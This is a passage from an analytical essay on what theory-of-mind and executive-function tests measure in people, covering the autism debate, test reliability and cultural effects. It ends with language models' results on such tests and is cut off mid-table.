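| Strange Stories and false belief | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Animations and false belief | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Animations and Strange Stories | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Eyes test and false belief | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Eyes test and Strange Stories | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Eyes test and animations | 0.07 | 0.16 |

If all four tests measured a single ability, the corrected correlations would be close to 1. These correlations are rough estimates, particularly for the Eyes test, because Montgomery and colleagues used a version with only ten photographs and a reliability of 0.31. But poor reliability clearly doesn't explain all of the disagreement between the tests.

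The three tests that involve following a story did form a single factor in a factor analysis. Montgomery and colleagues call it "protagonist perspective" and describe it as explaining what characters do by what they think and want. People who scored higher on it tended to have larger vocabularies (r = 0.28). The Eyes test wasn't part of this factor.

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, offer an explanation. They argue that most of the classic tests don't require people to represent another person's mental state. A real test of theory of mind, they say, must make test-takers represent what someone else thinks and keep it separate from what other people think or from the facts. False-belief tasks and Strange Stories meet both conditions. The Eyes test doesn't, because test-takers can match a face to the word "hostile" by appearance alone. Quesque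 and Rossetti also exclude the animations, but this fits the students' results less well, since their scores on the animations were related to their scores on the stories.

Other samples give different patterns. Montgomery and colleagues cite a study of 466 schoolchildren in which the Eyes test, Strange Stories and false-belief questions formed one factor, and another of 107 children in which Strange Stories and false belief correlated at only 0.06. In *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, the Eyes test correlated at 0.42 with Strange Stories among 89 children and adults, but also at 0.35 with control stories about physical events, which involve no reasoning about minds. Much of the apparent agreement may therefore come from age or general comprehension.

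### The dispute over autism

Psychologists have drawn their strongest conclusions from these tests in research on autism. In 1985, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith reported that autistic children tended to fail the false-belief task. Baron-Cohen and others built on this finding to argue that autistic people have a specific deficit in theory of mind, and that this deficit explains their difficulties with communication and social life.

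This account was attractive partly because it made sense of several results. Early studies found large differences between autistic and non-autistic people on the Eyes test and Strange Stories, even when the autistic people had passed false-belief tasks. A 1986 study seemed to deal with the problem of language by using pictures. Children had to put four pictures in order. In one set, a boy takes a girl's teddy bear while she is smelling a flower, and she is astonished when she turns round. The autistic children did badly on sets like this but almost perfectly on sets about physical events, such as a rock rolling down a hill.

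Gernsbacher and Yergeau think the whole account is wrong, and harmful to autistic people because it undermines their credibility and autonomy. Part of their case is that many autistic people pass the tests, although Baron-Cohen wrote repeatedly that "mindblindness" was "universal in applying to all individuals on the autistic spectrum". Many people who aren't autistic also fail them, including children with Down syndrome, epilepsy or language impairments. Baron-Cohen has since accepted that the difficulty may not be specific to autism.

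Communication difficulties are part of the definition of autism, so autistic and non-autistic people will tend to score differently on a test that relies on language, whether or not they differ in theory of mind. In some studies, children's vocabulary predicted their false-belief scores better than an autism diagnosis did.

They also argue that the original findings don't replicate. The early studies were small, with 20 autistic children in 1985 and 21 in 1986. Four teams repeated the picture-ordering experiment, and none found the original difference. On Strange Stories, the groups in the original studies differed by an average of 1.70 standard deviations, which would put the average autistic participant below more than 95% of the comparison group. In more than a dozen replications, the average difference was 0.23, which would put the average autistic participant below about 59%.

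This seriously weakens the case for a large deficit, but it doesn't show that there is no difference. Gernsbacher and Yergeau report a confidence interval for the replications that includes zero (−0.479 to 0.021), but it is a 99.9% interval, which is much wider than the usual 95% one. The 95% interval would run from about −0.38 to −0.08 and exclude zero, so the replications are better evidence of a small average difference than of none.

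Some of their other evidence is also less decisive than it looks. They list 19 studies in which autistic people were good at understanding other people's intentions, goals and desires. In one, autistic preschoolers understood what an adult was trying to do and helped. Such findings count heavily against the claim, which some writers have made explicitly, that autistic people see others as mindless objects. But most of the studies are about intentions and goals, and someone can see that a man is reaching for a cup without realizing that he is wrong about what's in it. A few bear more directly on reasoning about thoughts. In one, autistic preschoolers understood that thoughts can be false, and in another, autistic adults inferred a partner's thoughts and feelings as well as other adults did.

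*Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a blog post on a campaign website, argues that the low correlations between tests don't undermine the deficit account, because the tests measure different aspects of the deficit. Tests of eyesight and hearing don't correlate much either, and both are valid. But if theory of mind tests measure several different things, a low score on one of them isn't evidence of a general deficit in theory of mind.

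The results from Oakley and colleagues partly support each side. They compared 19 autistic adults with a control group that had similar levels of alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own emotions. Alexithymia is common among autistic people but also affects others. Everyone took the Eyes test and watched a 15-minute film about four people socialising, which paused for questions such as what a character was thinking.

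| Comparison | Eyes test (out of 36) | Film test (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| Not autistic | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| High alexithymia | 24.7 | 34.7 |
| Low alexithymia | 27.4 | 33.2 |

When the groups were matched for alexithymia, autistic and non-autistic people scored almost the same on the Eyes test, while people with high alexithymia did worse whether or not they were autistic. On the film test, alexithymia made little difference, but the autistic group scored 1.14 standard deviations lower than the control group. The two groups did about equally well on questions about plot details, so inattention is unlikely to explain the gap. Oakley and colleagues conclude that the Eyes test measures emotion recognition, and that autistic people do have some difficulty with theory of mind.

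The study was small, and only 14 participants had high alexithymia. One could also object that recognising an emotion is one way to understand a mental state. Oakley and colleagues respond that some people have trouble with only one of these. Young people with conduct disorder, for instance, do badly on the Eyes test but about average on other theory-of-mind tasks. If Oakley and colleagues are right, some earlier studies found an autistic disadvantage on the Eyes test because they happened to recruit more people with alexithymia.

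The remaining differences may also have a broader explanation. *Judging meaning* (2020) found that autistic and non-autistic adults' scores on the animations and a test with awkward dialogues correlated with their scores on tests of grammar and of drawing inferences from stories. Grammar doesn't seem to be part of theory of mind, so the tests probably had something else in common, such as understanding communication. The differences between the groups were fairly small on most of the tests, and some autistic people did well on them despite having great difficulty in everyday social life.

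I think this evidence rules out the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. It is still compatible with the weaker claim that some ways of reasoning about other people's thoughts are harder on average for autistic people than for non-autistic people, with a lot of overlap between the groups.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

In all of these tests, a misunderstanding is attributed to the person taking the test. In 2012, Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, which he called the "double empathy problem". Similarly, a Korean speaker and a French speaker can fail to follow each other without either having a language deficit.

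*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which non-autistic people struggled to identify autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and overestimated how egocentric autistic people were. Autistic people often speak more directly, which some non-autistic people find rude but other autistic people tend to welcome.

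If the problem is a mismatch, autistic people should communicate well with each other. Crompton and her co-authors tested this in 2020 by having a researcher tell a story to one person, who retold it to the next, and so on down a chain. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* reports that 72 adults took part, with 24 each in autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains. The autistic chains preserved as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost details faster. People also reported better rapport with partners from their own group.

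The result was elegant, but each condition had only three chains of eight people. One forgetful person early in a chain can distort the story for everyone after them, so 24 people in three chains provide much less evidence than 24 separate pairs would.

The 2025 follow-up was much larger, with 311 participants in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, arranged in chains of six. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. As before, the researchers found no overall difference between autistic and non-autistic chains. But the mixed chains did just as well, so the main finding of 2020 did not replicate. The data favoured a statistical model that ignored the type of chain by about 8 to 1 for the fictional story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage.

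In one exception, autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic chains (p = 0.042). Nobody had predicted this, it didn't happen with the factual passage, and with so many comparisons it could easily be chance.

The results for rapport were also inconsistent. People retelling the story in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher, on a 500-point scale, than people in mixed chains did, but people in autistic chains gave no higher ratings than those in mixed chains. Listeners who knew whether their partner was autistic gave ratings about 20 points higher than those who didn't, which suggests that disclosing a diagnosis may help a little.

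Crompton and colleagues suggest the participants in the second study varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, and these differences may have mattered more than autism. The autistic participants were also younger than those in the 2020 study, and younger people may work harder to hide their autistic traits. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results. For now, the 2020 finding about mixed chains looks unreliable.

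Milton's proposal doesn't depend on that one experiment. Real conversations go back and forth, which gives people many more chances to misread each other than retelling a story does. Retelling takes attention, memory and clear speech, but people can do it well without working out what their partner believes, so the success of the autistic chains isn't strong evidence that autistic people would do well on the film test. All the participants used speech and their average IQ was high, so the results may not apply to autistic people who don't speak or who have an intellectual disability.

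Double empathy also matters for the norming sample of an AGI battery. Most people in a representative sample aren't autistic, and if the faces, stories and answer keys also come from non-autistic people, the battery will measure how well someone understands the majority. Evaluators could add items about what autistic people think and feel, which would probably lower many non-autistic people's percentiles for social cognition.

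### What a low score supports

A single low score is very weak evidence of a person's usual level. Suppose someone scores 23 on the Eyes test, at about the 14th percentile of the comparison sample. The standard deviation is 3.7 and the correlation between repeated attempts is 0.65, so the margin of error is about 4 points either way. The person's usual score could be anywhere from 19 to 27, or from about the 1st percentile to the 50th.

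A low score, even if accurate, has several possible explanations. The person may have a small vocabulary, or may be bad at recognising emotions in faces but good at working out what people believe. To tell these explanations apart, an examiner would need other tests that make different demands. A control test is especially useful, as it was for Oakley and colleagues. If someone understands the plots of several films and stories and knows all the words, but still can't say why the characters behave as they do, difficulty with theory of mind is a good explanation.

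Tests of social understanding probably have some value for predicting whether a person has trouble in real life, but not enough to judge an individual by. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list many studies, some with hundreds of participants, in which theory-of-mind scores failed to predict empathy, everyday social skills or friendships. They were looking for failures, so their list doesn't show how often the scores do predict these things. Yeung and colleagues cite research in which children's scores correlated with social competence, and the scores in *Judging meaning* predicted ratings of adults' difficulties with social communication. Asking people to rate themselves doesn't work well either. Gernsbacher and Yergeau report that about eight in ten American college students think they are better than average at understanding other people.

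All this is awkward for a battery that gives a single score for social cognition, as Burnell and colleagues propose. If a battery combines k tests with an average correlation of r, the internal consistency of the total is:

consistency = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The four tests in the student sample had an average correlation of 0.15, so their total would have a consistency of only 0.41. Four ordinary intelligence tests, with correlations of about 0.475, would reach 0.78. Evaluators would need about 23 social tests to reach 0.80, and even then the total would be hard to interpret, because two people could get the same score when one is good at reading faces and the other at explaining lies.

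"Social cognition" therefore seems to refer to a group of loosely related abilities. A battery can score some of them separately. The best supported is reasoning about what characters in a story think and want, though even this overlaps with language ability. The profile Burnell and colleagues propose would be more informative if it showed separate scores for social perception, theory of mind and social skills, alongside the test-taker's vocabulary. The Eyes test would then belong under social perception, so a person who did badly on it could still score well on theory of mind.

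## What tests of executive function measure in people

Tests of executive function have answers that the examiner knows, such as which pile a card belongs in, so they avoid the guesswork of social tests that ask what someone in a photograph was feeling. But executive functions regulate other abilities, so every test of them also depends on another ability, such as reading words, telling colours apart or remembering letters. For this reason, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues warn in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2000) that a low score on one executive test doesn't necessarily mean that a person's executive functions are impaired.

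### Three tests and several ways to fail them

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker has to find a hidden sorting rule (colour, shape or number) and then notice when it changes. *Poor Cognitive Flexibility in Eating Disorders* describes a computer version with up to 128 cards, in which the rule changes after ten correct sorts in a row, up to five times.

Even someone who reasons perfectly will make mistakes. Suppose each card would go to a different pile under each rule. The test-taker has to guess the first rule, which takes one wrong guess on average. After each of the five changes, she makes one error before she learns that the old rule has stopped working, and half the time she makes another before she finds the new one. She will make 8.5 errors on average, and between 5 and 12 depending on luck, which is fewer than the 14 allowed under the 2025 AGI definition.

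Other errors have many possible causes:

| What the test-taker does | What might explain it |
|---|---|
| Keeps sorting by colour after colour has stopped being right | Trouble switching to a new rule |
| Sorts seven cards correctly, then slips although the rule hasn't changed | A lapse of attention or working memory |
| Takes forty cards to find the first rule | Slow reasoning, or a misunderstanding of the task |
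| Confuses the red cards with the green ones | Colour-blindness |

Examiners call the first kind "perseverative" errors and count them separately. *Large Neutral Amino Acids (LNAAs) Supplementation Improves Neuropsychological Performances in Adult Patients*, a treatment study that used the test, interprets these errors as difficulty switching rules and the remaining errors as absent-mindedness. The 2025 definition uses only the total, so it doesn't distinguish between the four people in the table.

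The Stroop task has a more precise measure. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students a version in which a word appeared in red, blue, green or yellow, and the student pressed the key for that colour as fast as possible. The word named the same colour, named a different one or was unrelated to colour, such as "ship". If someone takes 650 milliseconds on average when the word names its own colour and 720 when it names a different one, the Stroop effect is the difference, 70 milliseconds. This subtraction removes general slowness, so a person with stiff fingers isn't at a disadvantage.

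Scores on the Stroop task also depend on reading ability. Naming the ink colour is hard because practised readers can't help reading the word, so a child who hasn't learned to read would have nothing to suppress and would show almost no Stroop effect. An examiner who looked only at the score might conclude that the child had superb inhibition. People also differ in how they trade speed for accuracy, so Hedge and colleagues calculated a separate score from the errors.

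The simplest n-back task uses one stream of letters instead of the two streams in the 2025 battery. In the two-back version, someone who sees K, T, K should press a key at the second K, then drop the first K from memory and compare the next letter with the T.

Suppose 20 of 60 letters are matches. A man who presses only when he is certain catches 8 of them and never presses by mistake. A woman who presses whenever a letter seems familiar catches all 20, but also presses for 12 of the other 40. Both are right on 48 of the 60 letters, or 80%, and would miss an 85% mark. The man may be forgetting letters or may just be cautious. The woman remembers which letters she saw but not when. Someone who never pressed the key would be right 67% of the time.

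### One ability or several?

Psychologists have described the card-sorting test as a measure of shifting, inhibition, flexibility, problem solving and categorisation. When Miyake and colleagues reviewed the field, hardly anyone had checked these descriptions independently. Scores on different executive tests usually correlated at 0.40 or less. Some patients with brain damage failed card sorting but could do the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs, while others showed the opposite pattern.

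The low correlations between tests of executive function might mean that there are several executive functions. But they could also come from poor reliability, or from the other abilities the tests require. If one test uses words and another uses shapes, people who are good with words will do better on the first for reasons unrelated to executive function.

Miyake and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a latent-variable analysis, which estimates what several tasks have in common. They gave simple tasks to 137 college students, with several for each of three functions:

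- Shifting: switching between tasks, for example between adding and subtracting.
- Updating: monitoring the contents of working memory and replacing what is out of date.
- Inhibition: holding back a dominant response.

The tasks for each function look different, so what they share is probably the function itself. For instance, only one of the shifting tasks requires arithmetic, so arithmetic can't explain why people who do well on that task also do well on the others.

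A task's loading is how strongly its scores reflect the underlying ability. If two inhibition tasks each have a loading of 0.6, their scores will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If one is instead a shifting task with the same loading, and shifting and inhibition correlate at 0.5, the scores will correlate at only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.18. The tests will look almost unrelated even though the abilities behind them are moderately related.

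Miyake and colleagues found that shifting between tasks, updating working memory and inhibiting responses were moderately correlated but clearly separable. Card sorting depended mostly on shifting, and the Tower of Hanoi, which looks like a test of planning, depended mostly on inhibition. Doing two tasks at once wasn't related to any of the three.

Extracting what several tests have in common is the best defence of executive tests against the charge of task impurity. *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions* (Miyake and Friedman, 2012) still recommends the method for that reason. But this only defends using several tests together. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* reports loadings of 0.40 to 0.71. Squaring them shows that the function explained between 16% and 50% of the variation in scores on a task, so half or more came from something else.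 An examiner who gives one person one test can't separate the two.

The three-part structure has also changed. When Miyake, Friedman and others added a common executive ability to the model, shifting and updating still explained something beyond it, but inhibition didn't. They interpret the common ability as keeping a goal in mind. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed* argues that this ability is just the speed at which people take in information. If so, a person who scores low on it might be slow rather than disorganised.

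Re-analyses of published data haven't identified a definitive structure of executive function for adults or for children. Most published studies had small samples and reported excellent model fits, so researchers may have left results with poorer fits unpublished. Wray, Kowalski and colleagues (2020), in *Executive functions form a single construct and are associated with schooling*, found one ability rather than three in samples from three low- and middle-income countries.

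Inhibition is the most disputed of the three. *Response Inhibition and Interference Suppression in Individuals With Down Syndrome* cites work by Rey-Mermet and colleagues, who found that holding back a dominant response and ignoring distractions are separable abilities in both young and older adults. But researchers who doubt that people differ in any general ability to inhibit also cite Rey-Mermet's work. The split between the two abilities could also come from the scoring. *Age-related change in inhibitory processes when controlling working memory capacity* points out that psychologists score tests of some kinds of inhibition by speed and tests of others by accuracy, so a difference in speed could look like a difference in inhibition.

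Results from Hedge and colleagues show how weakly scores on different tests can be related. They gave about 100 students the Stroop task and three others that psychologists use to study impulsivity and inhibition. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points and ignore the arrows around it. In the go/no-go task, they press a key for three letters but not for a fourth. In the stop-signal task, they try to cancel a key press when they hear a tone.

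| Pair of tests | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop and flanker (extra time) | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Go/no-go and stop-signal | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Stroop (extra time) and stop-signal | –0.06 | –0.11 |

The two tests of stopping seem to measure much the same thing. Scores on the Stroop and flanker tasks are barely correlated, and Stroop scores don't indicate how well someone can stop. Hedge and colleagues offer the corrected figures as rough illustrations. Still, a large Stroop effect doesn't necessarily mean that a person has poor inhibition in general, because inhibition may not be a single general ability.

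### A dependable effect and an unreliable test

The Stroop effect is one of the most dependable findings in psychology. Hedge and colleagues cite a project in which many laboratories tried to reproduce well-known effects, and every attempt to find the Stroop effect succeeded. Experimenters want everyone to show about the same effect, so a task that suits them may be poor for comparing people. Comparison requires differences between people that stay similar when they are retested a month later.

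Here are some invented results for five people who took the test twice:

| Person | Effect in March | Effect in April |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 ms | 112 ms |
| Ben | 104 ms | 90 ms |
| Chloe | 88 ms | 107 ms |
| Dev | 110 ms | 97 ms |
| Ella | 101 ms | 94 ms |

All five people show the effect both times, and the average barely changes, from 99.6 to 100 milliseconds. But Chloe and Ben trade places, with Chloe going from the smallest effect to the second largest. Her result in March would therefore have given an employer little reason to pick her for a job that requires concentration.

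Leaving aside practice and other changes that affect everyone, reliability is:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

If people's true effects have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20, reliability is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 40, the same error would give a reliability of 0.8, even though the test would be no more precise, because larger differences between people are easier to detect.

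In the real data, students repeated the tasks after three weeks. The Stroop effect had a reliability of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another, which is respectable but below the 0.8 that clinicians typically require. The flanker effect was less reliable, at 0.40 and 0.57, because students differed less from one another on it. Its measurement error was smaller than the Stroop effect's, at about 15 milliseconds compared with 21 to 24. The figures for the first group imply that students' true effects had a standard deviation of only about 12 milliseconds on the flanker task and about 26 on the Stroop task.

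Subtraction causes much of the low reliability. In the first group, the students' average times on the two kinds of flanker trial had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between those averages had a reliability of only 0.40. Subtracting one average from the other removes consistent differences in speed between people but keeps the measurement error from both averages.

An error of this size matters when a test has a pass mark. The 2025 AGI definition requires a Stroop effect under 90 milliseconds. A person whose usual effect is 80 would miss that mark about one time in three, if the error were as large as in these studies. (Hedge and colleagues had people press keys instead of naming colours aloud, so the figures for a spoken version could differ.)

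Another problem with the card-sorting test is its reliability over repeated attempts, which *Low-dose add-on memantine treatment may improve cognitive performance and self-reported health conditions* gives as 0.57. Miyake and colleagues note that executive functions matter most when a task is new, and people may also change strategy between attempts. Someone who has taken the test before already knows that the rule will change without warning, which is most of what she had to discover the first time.

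Researchers can partly fix the low reliability of these tasks. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that a modified flanker task, and a task combining the Stroop with a similar task, measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials each. The modifications encourage people to process the conflicting information instead of ignoring it. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which draws on data from more than 250 people, finds that more trials also improve reliability, and that researchers may need to test people on more than one day to measure a stable trait.

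Lengthening the tests is a less attractive solution. Tripling a test's length would raise its reliability from 0.60 to 0.82, according to the formula for combining tests in the last section. But the Stroop task in the Hedge study already took about 20 minutes, so tripling it would take about an hour, and by the end people's scores might depend mostly on their patience.

Low reliability matters much less when researchers compare groups. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, so a researcher can find that tired people have a larger Stroop effect than rested people without being able to tell which of two tired people has the larger effect. Hedge and colleagues stress that their results don't make the tasks invalid or prevent researchers from using them to compare groups.

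### Executive function in daily life

Psychologists can also measure executive function by asking people who know the test-taker. A parent might rate how often a child loses her homework or starts a project without the materials. If these ratings and the laboratory tests measure the same thing, they should agree fairly well.

People's scores on tests of executive function mostly don't match ratings of their executive function. *Do performance-based measures and ratings of executive function assess the same construct?* (Toplak, West and Stanovich, 2013) reviews 286 correlations between the two, from 20 studies of children and adults. Only 68 (24%) were statistically significant, and the median correlation was 0.19. At that correlation, people at the 10th percentile on a test would on average be at about the 40th percentile on the ratings. Poor reliability explains only part of the weak correlation.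 If the tests had a reliability of 0.6 and the ratings 0.8, the corrected correlation would still be 0.27.

Toplak and colleagues conclude that the tests measure how efficiently someone's mental abilities work, and the ratings measure how well the person pursues goals. A man might be able to keep seven instructions in mind and still start his tax return the day after the deadline. In a test, the examiner chooses the goal, lays out the materials and tells him when to begin, but nobody does this for his tax return.

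The ratings are also imperfect. A teacher may mistake boredom for poor planning, and a disorganised man with an organised wife may seem to manage well. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the tests are wrong, but it is a reason for examiners not to substitute a test score for finding out how someone copes in daily life.

People can do well on tests of executive function and still be unable to organise their day. Clinicians have long known that patients with frontal lobe damage can have severe problems controlling their behaviour and functioning in everyday life. Yet Miyake and colleagues cite studies in which some of these patients did remarkably well on IQ tests and other well-defined tasks. In a 1991 study by Shallice and Burgess, some even had no trouble with the complex tests that psychologists use to detect frontal damage.

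The tests are of some use for these patients, since people with frontal damage, as a group, tend to have difficulty with card sorting and similar tasks. But some people with damage elsewhere in the brain also do very badly, so a low score doesn't tell a doctor where the injury is. *Frontal Regions and Executive Function Testing*, a study of brain-injured patients, also finds only a weak relationship between executive functions and particular brain regions. It keeps the idea of executive function but recommends better tests and a theory based on networks of regions.

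Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) shows the same gap between group and individual results. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia cites many studies in which children and adults with ADHD, as a group, did worse than others on both tests and ratings of executive function. This is good evidence that the tests measure something relevant to the condition. But most people with ADHD can still score in the normal range even if their group's average is lower.

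Suppose the average person with ADHD scores half a standard deviation below the average person without it, and an examiner calls a score low if it is in the bottom 5% for people without ADHD. Then about 13% of people with ADHD will get a low score, and about 31% will score above the average for people without ADHD. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 have ADHD, about 6 of them will get low scores, as will about 48 of the other 950, so most of the people with low scores won't have ADHD.

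These numbers are illustrative, and a clinician would also look at the kinds of errors the person makes and ask about work and home. A low card-sorting score might then prompt the clinician to ask, for example, whether the person struggles when plans change.

*On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* also reviews evidence that links cognitive control to addiction, impulsivity and mental illness, and working memory to success at school. These abilities therefore probably matter outside the laboratory, but they are difficult to measure in one person with a few short tasks.

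### Schooling and culture

Most research on executive function has studied people who went to school. Schoolchildren spend years following rules that serve no immediate purpose, such as underlining every verb or reciting the alphabet backwards. In *Measuring the building blocks of everyday cognition*, Richland and Zhao (2023) suggest that psychologists have made the tests more precise by removing everyday context, but that this also requires people to reason with abstract rules. Scores may therefore partly reflect formal schooling.

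An early study of Kpelle farmers by Cole and Gay shows how large the effect might be. The farmers were ordinary adults who managed well in their own society but hadn't been to school. They sorted cards by colour, shape or number, and all of them understood the task and sorted the cards once. When asked to sort the same cards a different way, 35% didn't, and 84% didn't find a third way, although they had unlimited time.

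Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, tested the idea more systematically with 283 children and teenagers. They compared British children with Tsimane children in Bolivia, who had limited schooling, and with children from the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola, some of whom had never been to school. In one task, the children sorted cards by one feature and then had to switch to another. British children can nearly all do this by the age of five, so the results for children over ten are surprising:

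| Group | Schooling | Kept using the old rule after age ten |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | High-quality | None |
| Kunene, in school | High-quality | 1 of 41 (2%) |
| Tsimane | Limited | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| Kunene, not in school | None | 7 of 20 (35%) |

The groups also differed on tests other than card sorting. In one game, children had to show a fist when the experimenter showed an open palm, and a palm when the experimenter showed a fist. After adjusting for age and sex, the unschooled Kunene children got about three fewer right out of 15 than the British children. When asked to repeat lists of words, 27 of the 76 British children remembered more than four words, compared with 7 of 207 in the other three groups combined.

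Kroupin and colleagues considered whether the children had misunderstood the instructions. In every group, at least 90% passed the comprehension check for card sorting, which required them to sort correctly by the first rule. That shows they understood how to sort, but not necessarily that they understood the change of rule.

A more serious alternative is that poverty, illness or poor nutrition delayed the children's development. Kroupin and colleagues answer that such a delay would have to be enormous. If the card test measured a universal ability, a third of the unschooled children over ten would have less of it than British five-year-olds. But ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which few parents would ask of a five-year-old. This is a strong argument against reading the scores as a direct measure of such an ability, though it doesn't rule out a smaller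 effect of harsh conditions.

The researchers also imagine the reverse situation. A psychologist from the Himba, one of the Kunene peoples, might regard herding goats as a basic test of attention, since a herder has to keep track of the animals, the terrain and possible threats all day. Children in Boston would do terribly if she gave them a small herd, but she would be wrong to conclude that they couldn't pay attention.

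Only 20 of the unschooled Kunene children were over ten, so the true share of such children who keep using the old rule could be from about 18% to 57%. The British children came from a public science event at a university, so their families may have been unusually keen on education. Nobody assigned children to school at random, and Kroupin and colleagues say their data are consistent with schooling as the cause but don't prove it.

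Mazzaferro and colleagues argue that tests developed in Western settings don't validly measure executive function elsewhere, and that the study therefore mainly adds to existing evidence that unsuitable tests fail. On this view, researchers should use tasks that suit each setting.

Niebaum (2026) defends the standard tests in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*. He accepts that cultural factors probably explain the differences between groups, but asks whether the scores are still informative within a group. Using the same data, he found that older children scored higher in all three groups outside Britain. Among children in school, those with higher scores tended to do better in maths and reading. Many of these relationships remained after he adjusted for years of schooling.

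The relationships with maths and reading did get much weaker after the adjustment, however. Of the 18, 17 were statistically significant before it and only 6 afterwards, and neither of the two that involved card sorting was among those 6. The samples were small, so some real relationships may have been too weak to detect. But maths and reading are school subjects, and if card sorting measures skill at following arbitrary rules, it should predict how well children do at school whether or not that skill matters for anything else.

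Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, make this point and accept the compromise that executive function is partly universal and partly specific to a culture. But they don't want researchers to use only familiar tasks. A Himba child who herds goats today may start school next year, and a school-like test could show how ready she is for it. A familiar task would better show how well she manages now.

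The disagreement is therefore mostly about how scores should be used. Among people with similar schooling, a standard test can help predict who will cope with school-like demands. But it can't show which of two groups has better executive functions, because it probably doesn't measure them in the same way in both groups (a failure of measurement invariance).

The DeepMind framework reduces this problem by comparing machines only with adults who have finished upper secondary school, but that makes schooling part of the standard. A machine at the median for executive functions would match people with many years of practice at following arbitrary rules. Its score would be little evidence of how it compared with a Kpelle farmer planning a harvest.

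## What happens when language models take these tests

Language models have almost the opposite background to a Kpelle farmer. They learn mostly from text, including huge numbers of exercises and instructions, and probably descriptions of the tests. Yet they fail some social and executive tests that most adults find easy, and adding a few words to a question can turn a pass into a failure.

### The transparent bag

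Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models two kinds of false-belief story and compared their results with those of children in earlier studies. One kind resembles the story about Sally, and the other involves a container with a misleading label. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes his controversial conclusion that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in the models or the classic tests don't measure it in people.

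In one of the stories, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate", and she can't see inside. She reads the label. The correct answer is that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 and several other models gave that answer.

In 2023, Tomer Ullman responded to an early version of Kosinski's study by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. Models that had passed the original still answered that she would believe the bag contained chocolate.

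Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that people also did worse on the altered stories, though the models did significantly worse than the people. Critics had assumed that people would have no trouble with such changes. An evaluator therefore has to compare the two drops. Suppose people fall from 95% to 85% and a model falls from 95% to 45%. The altered stories are probably just harder, which may account for 10 points of the model's drop, but the other 40 need a different explanation.

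That explanation doesn't have to be a lack of theory of mind. As Hu and her co-authors (who include Ullman) point out, a model might not understand what "transparent" means, or might fail to connect it with what Sam can see. A control question about what Sam can see would help to separate these cases. If a model answers that Sam can see popcorn in the bag but believes it contains chocolate, its problem is with beliefs. An answer that she can't see what's in the bag would show that the model has failed to work out what is visible through transparent plastic.

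Turning a scene into text can also mislead the reader. A child watching puppets sees the bag, the label and everything else at once, but a writer chooses what to mention. Hu and colleagues give a version with the added detail that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the transparent bag. Readers may wonder why the writer mentioned this and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label.

### Later results on social tests

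Studies from 2022 to 2024 reached opposite conclusions about the same abilities. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. Another 2024 study found that GPT-4 beat people at sixth-order inferences, which involve six layers of thoughts about thoughts. But a 2023 study found that models got worse as the number of layers increased, and other studies found that models did poorly on conversations where the speakers knew different things.

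Hu and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean giving the same answers as people, or also reaching them by the same kind of computation. Most of the favourable studies tested only the answers, while most of the unfavourable ones used altered stories to test whether the computation was similar. Hu and colleagues prefer to ask about the computation, whereas Burnell and colleagues' framework measures what a system accomplishes, regardless of how.

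Scores on the standard benchmarks have risen, and GPT-5 (2025) earned the theory-of-mind points that GPT-4 had missed. A wider comparison comes from Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, who gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from 23 families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, and the largest had 141 billion parameters. The human figures come from earlier studies of the same tests. These are the main social and executive results, as of July 2026:

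| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories answered correctly | 98% | 77% | 91% |
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points | 9 points |
| Flanker: extra errors when the neighbours conflict | 6 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| Go/no-go: responses when the rule was to withhold | 21% | 25% | 0% |
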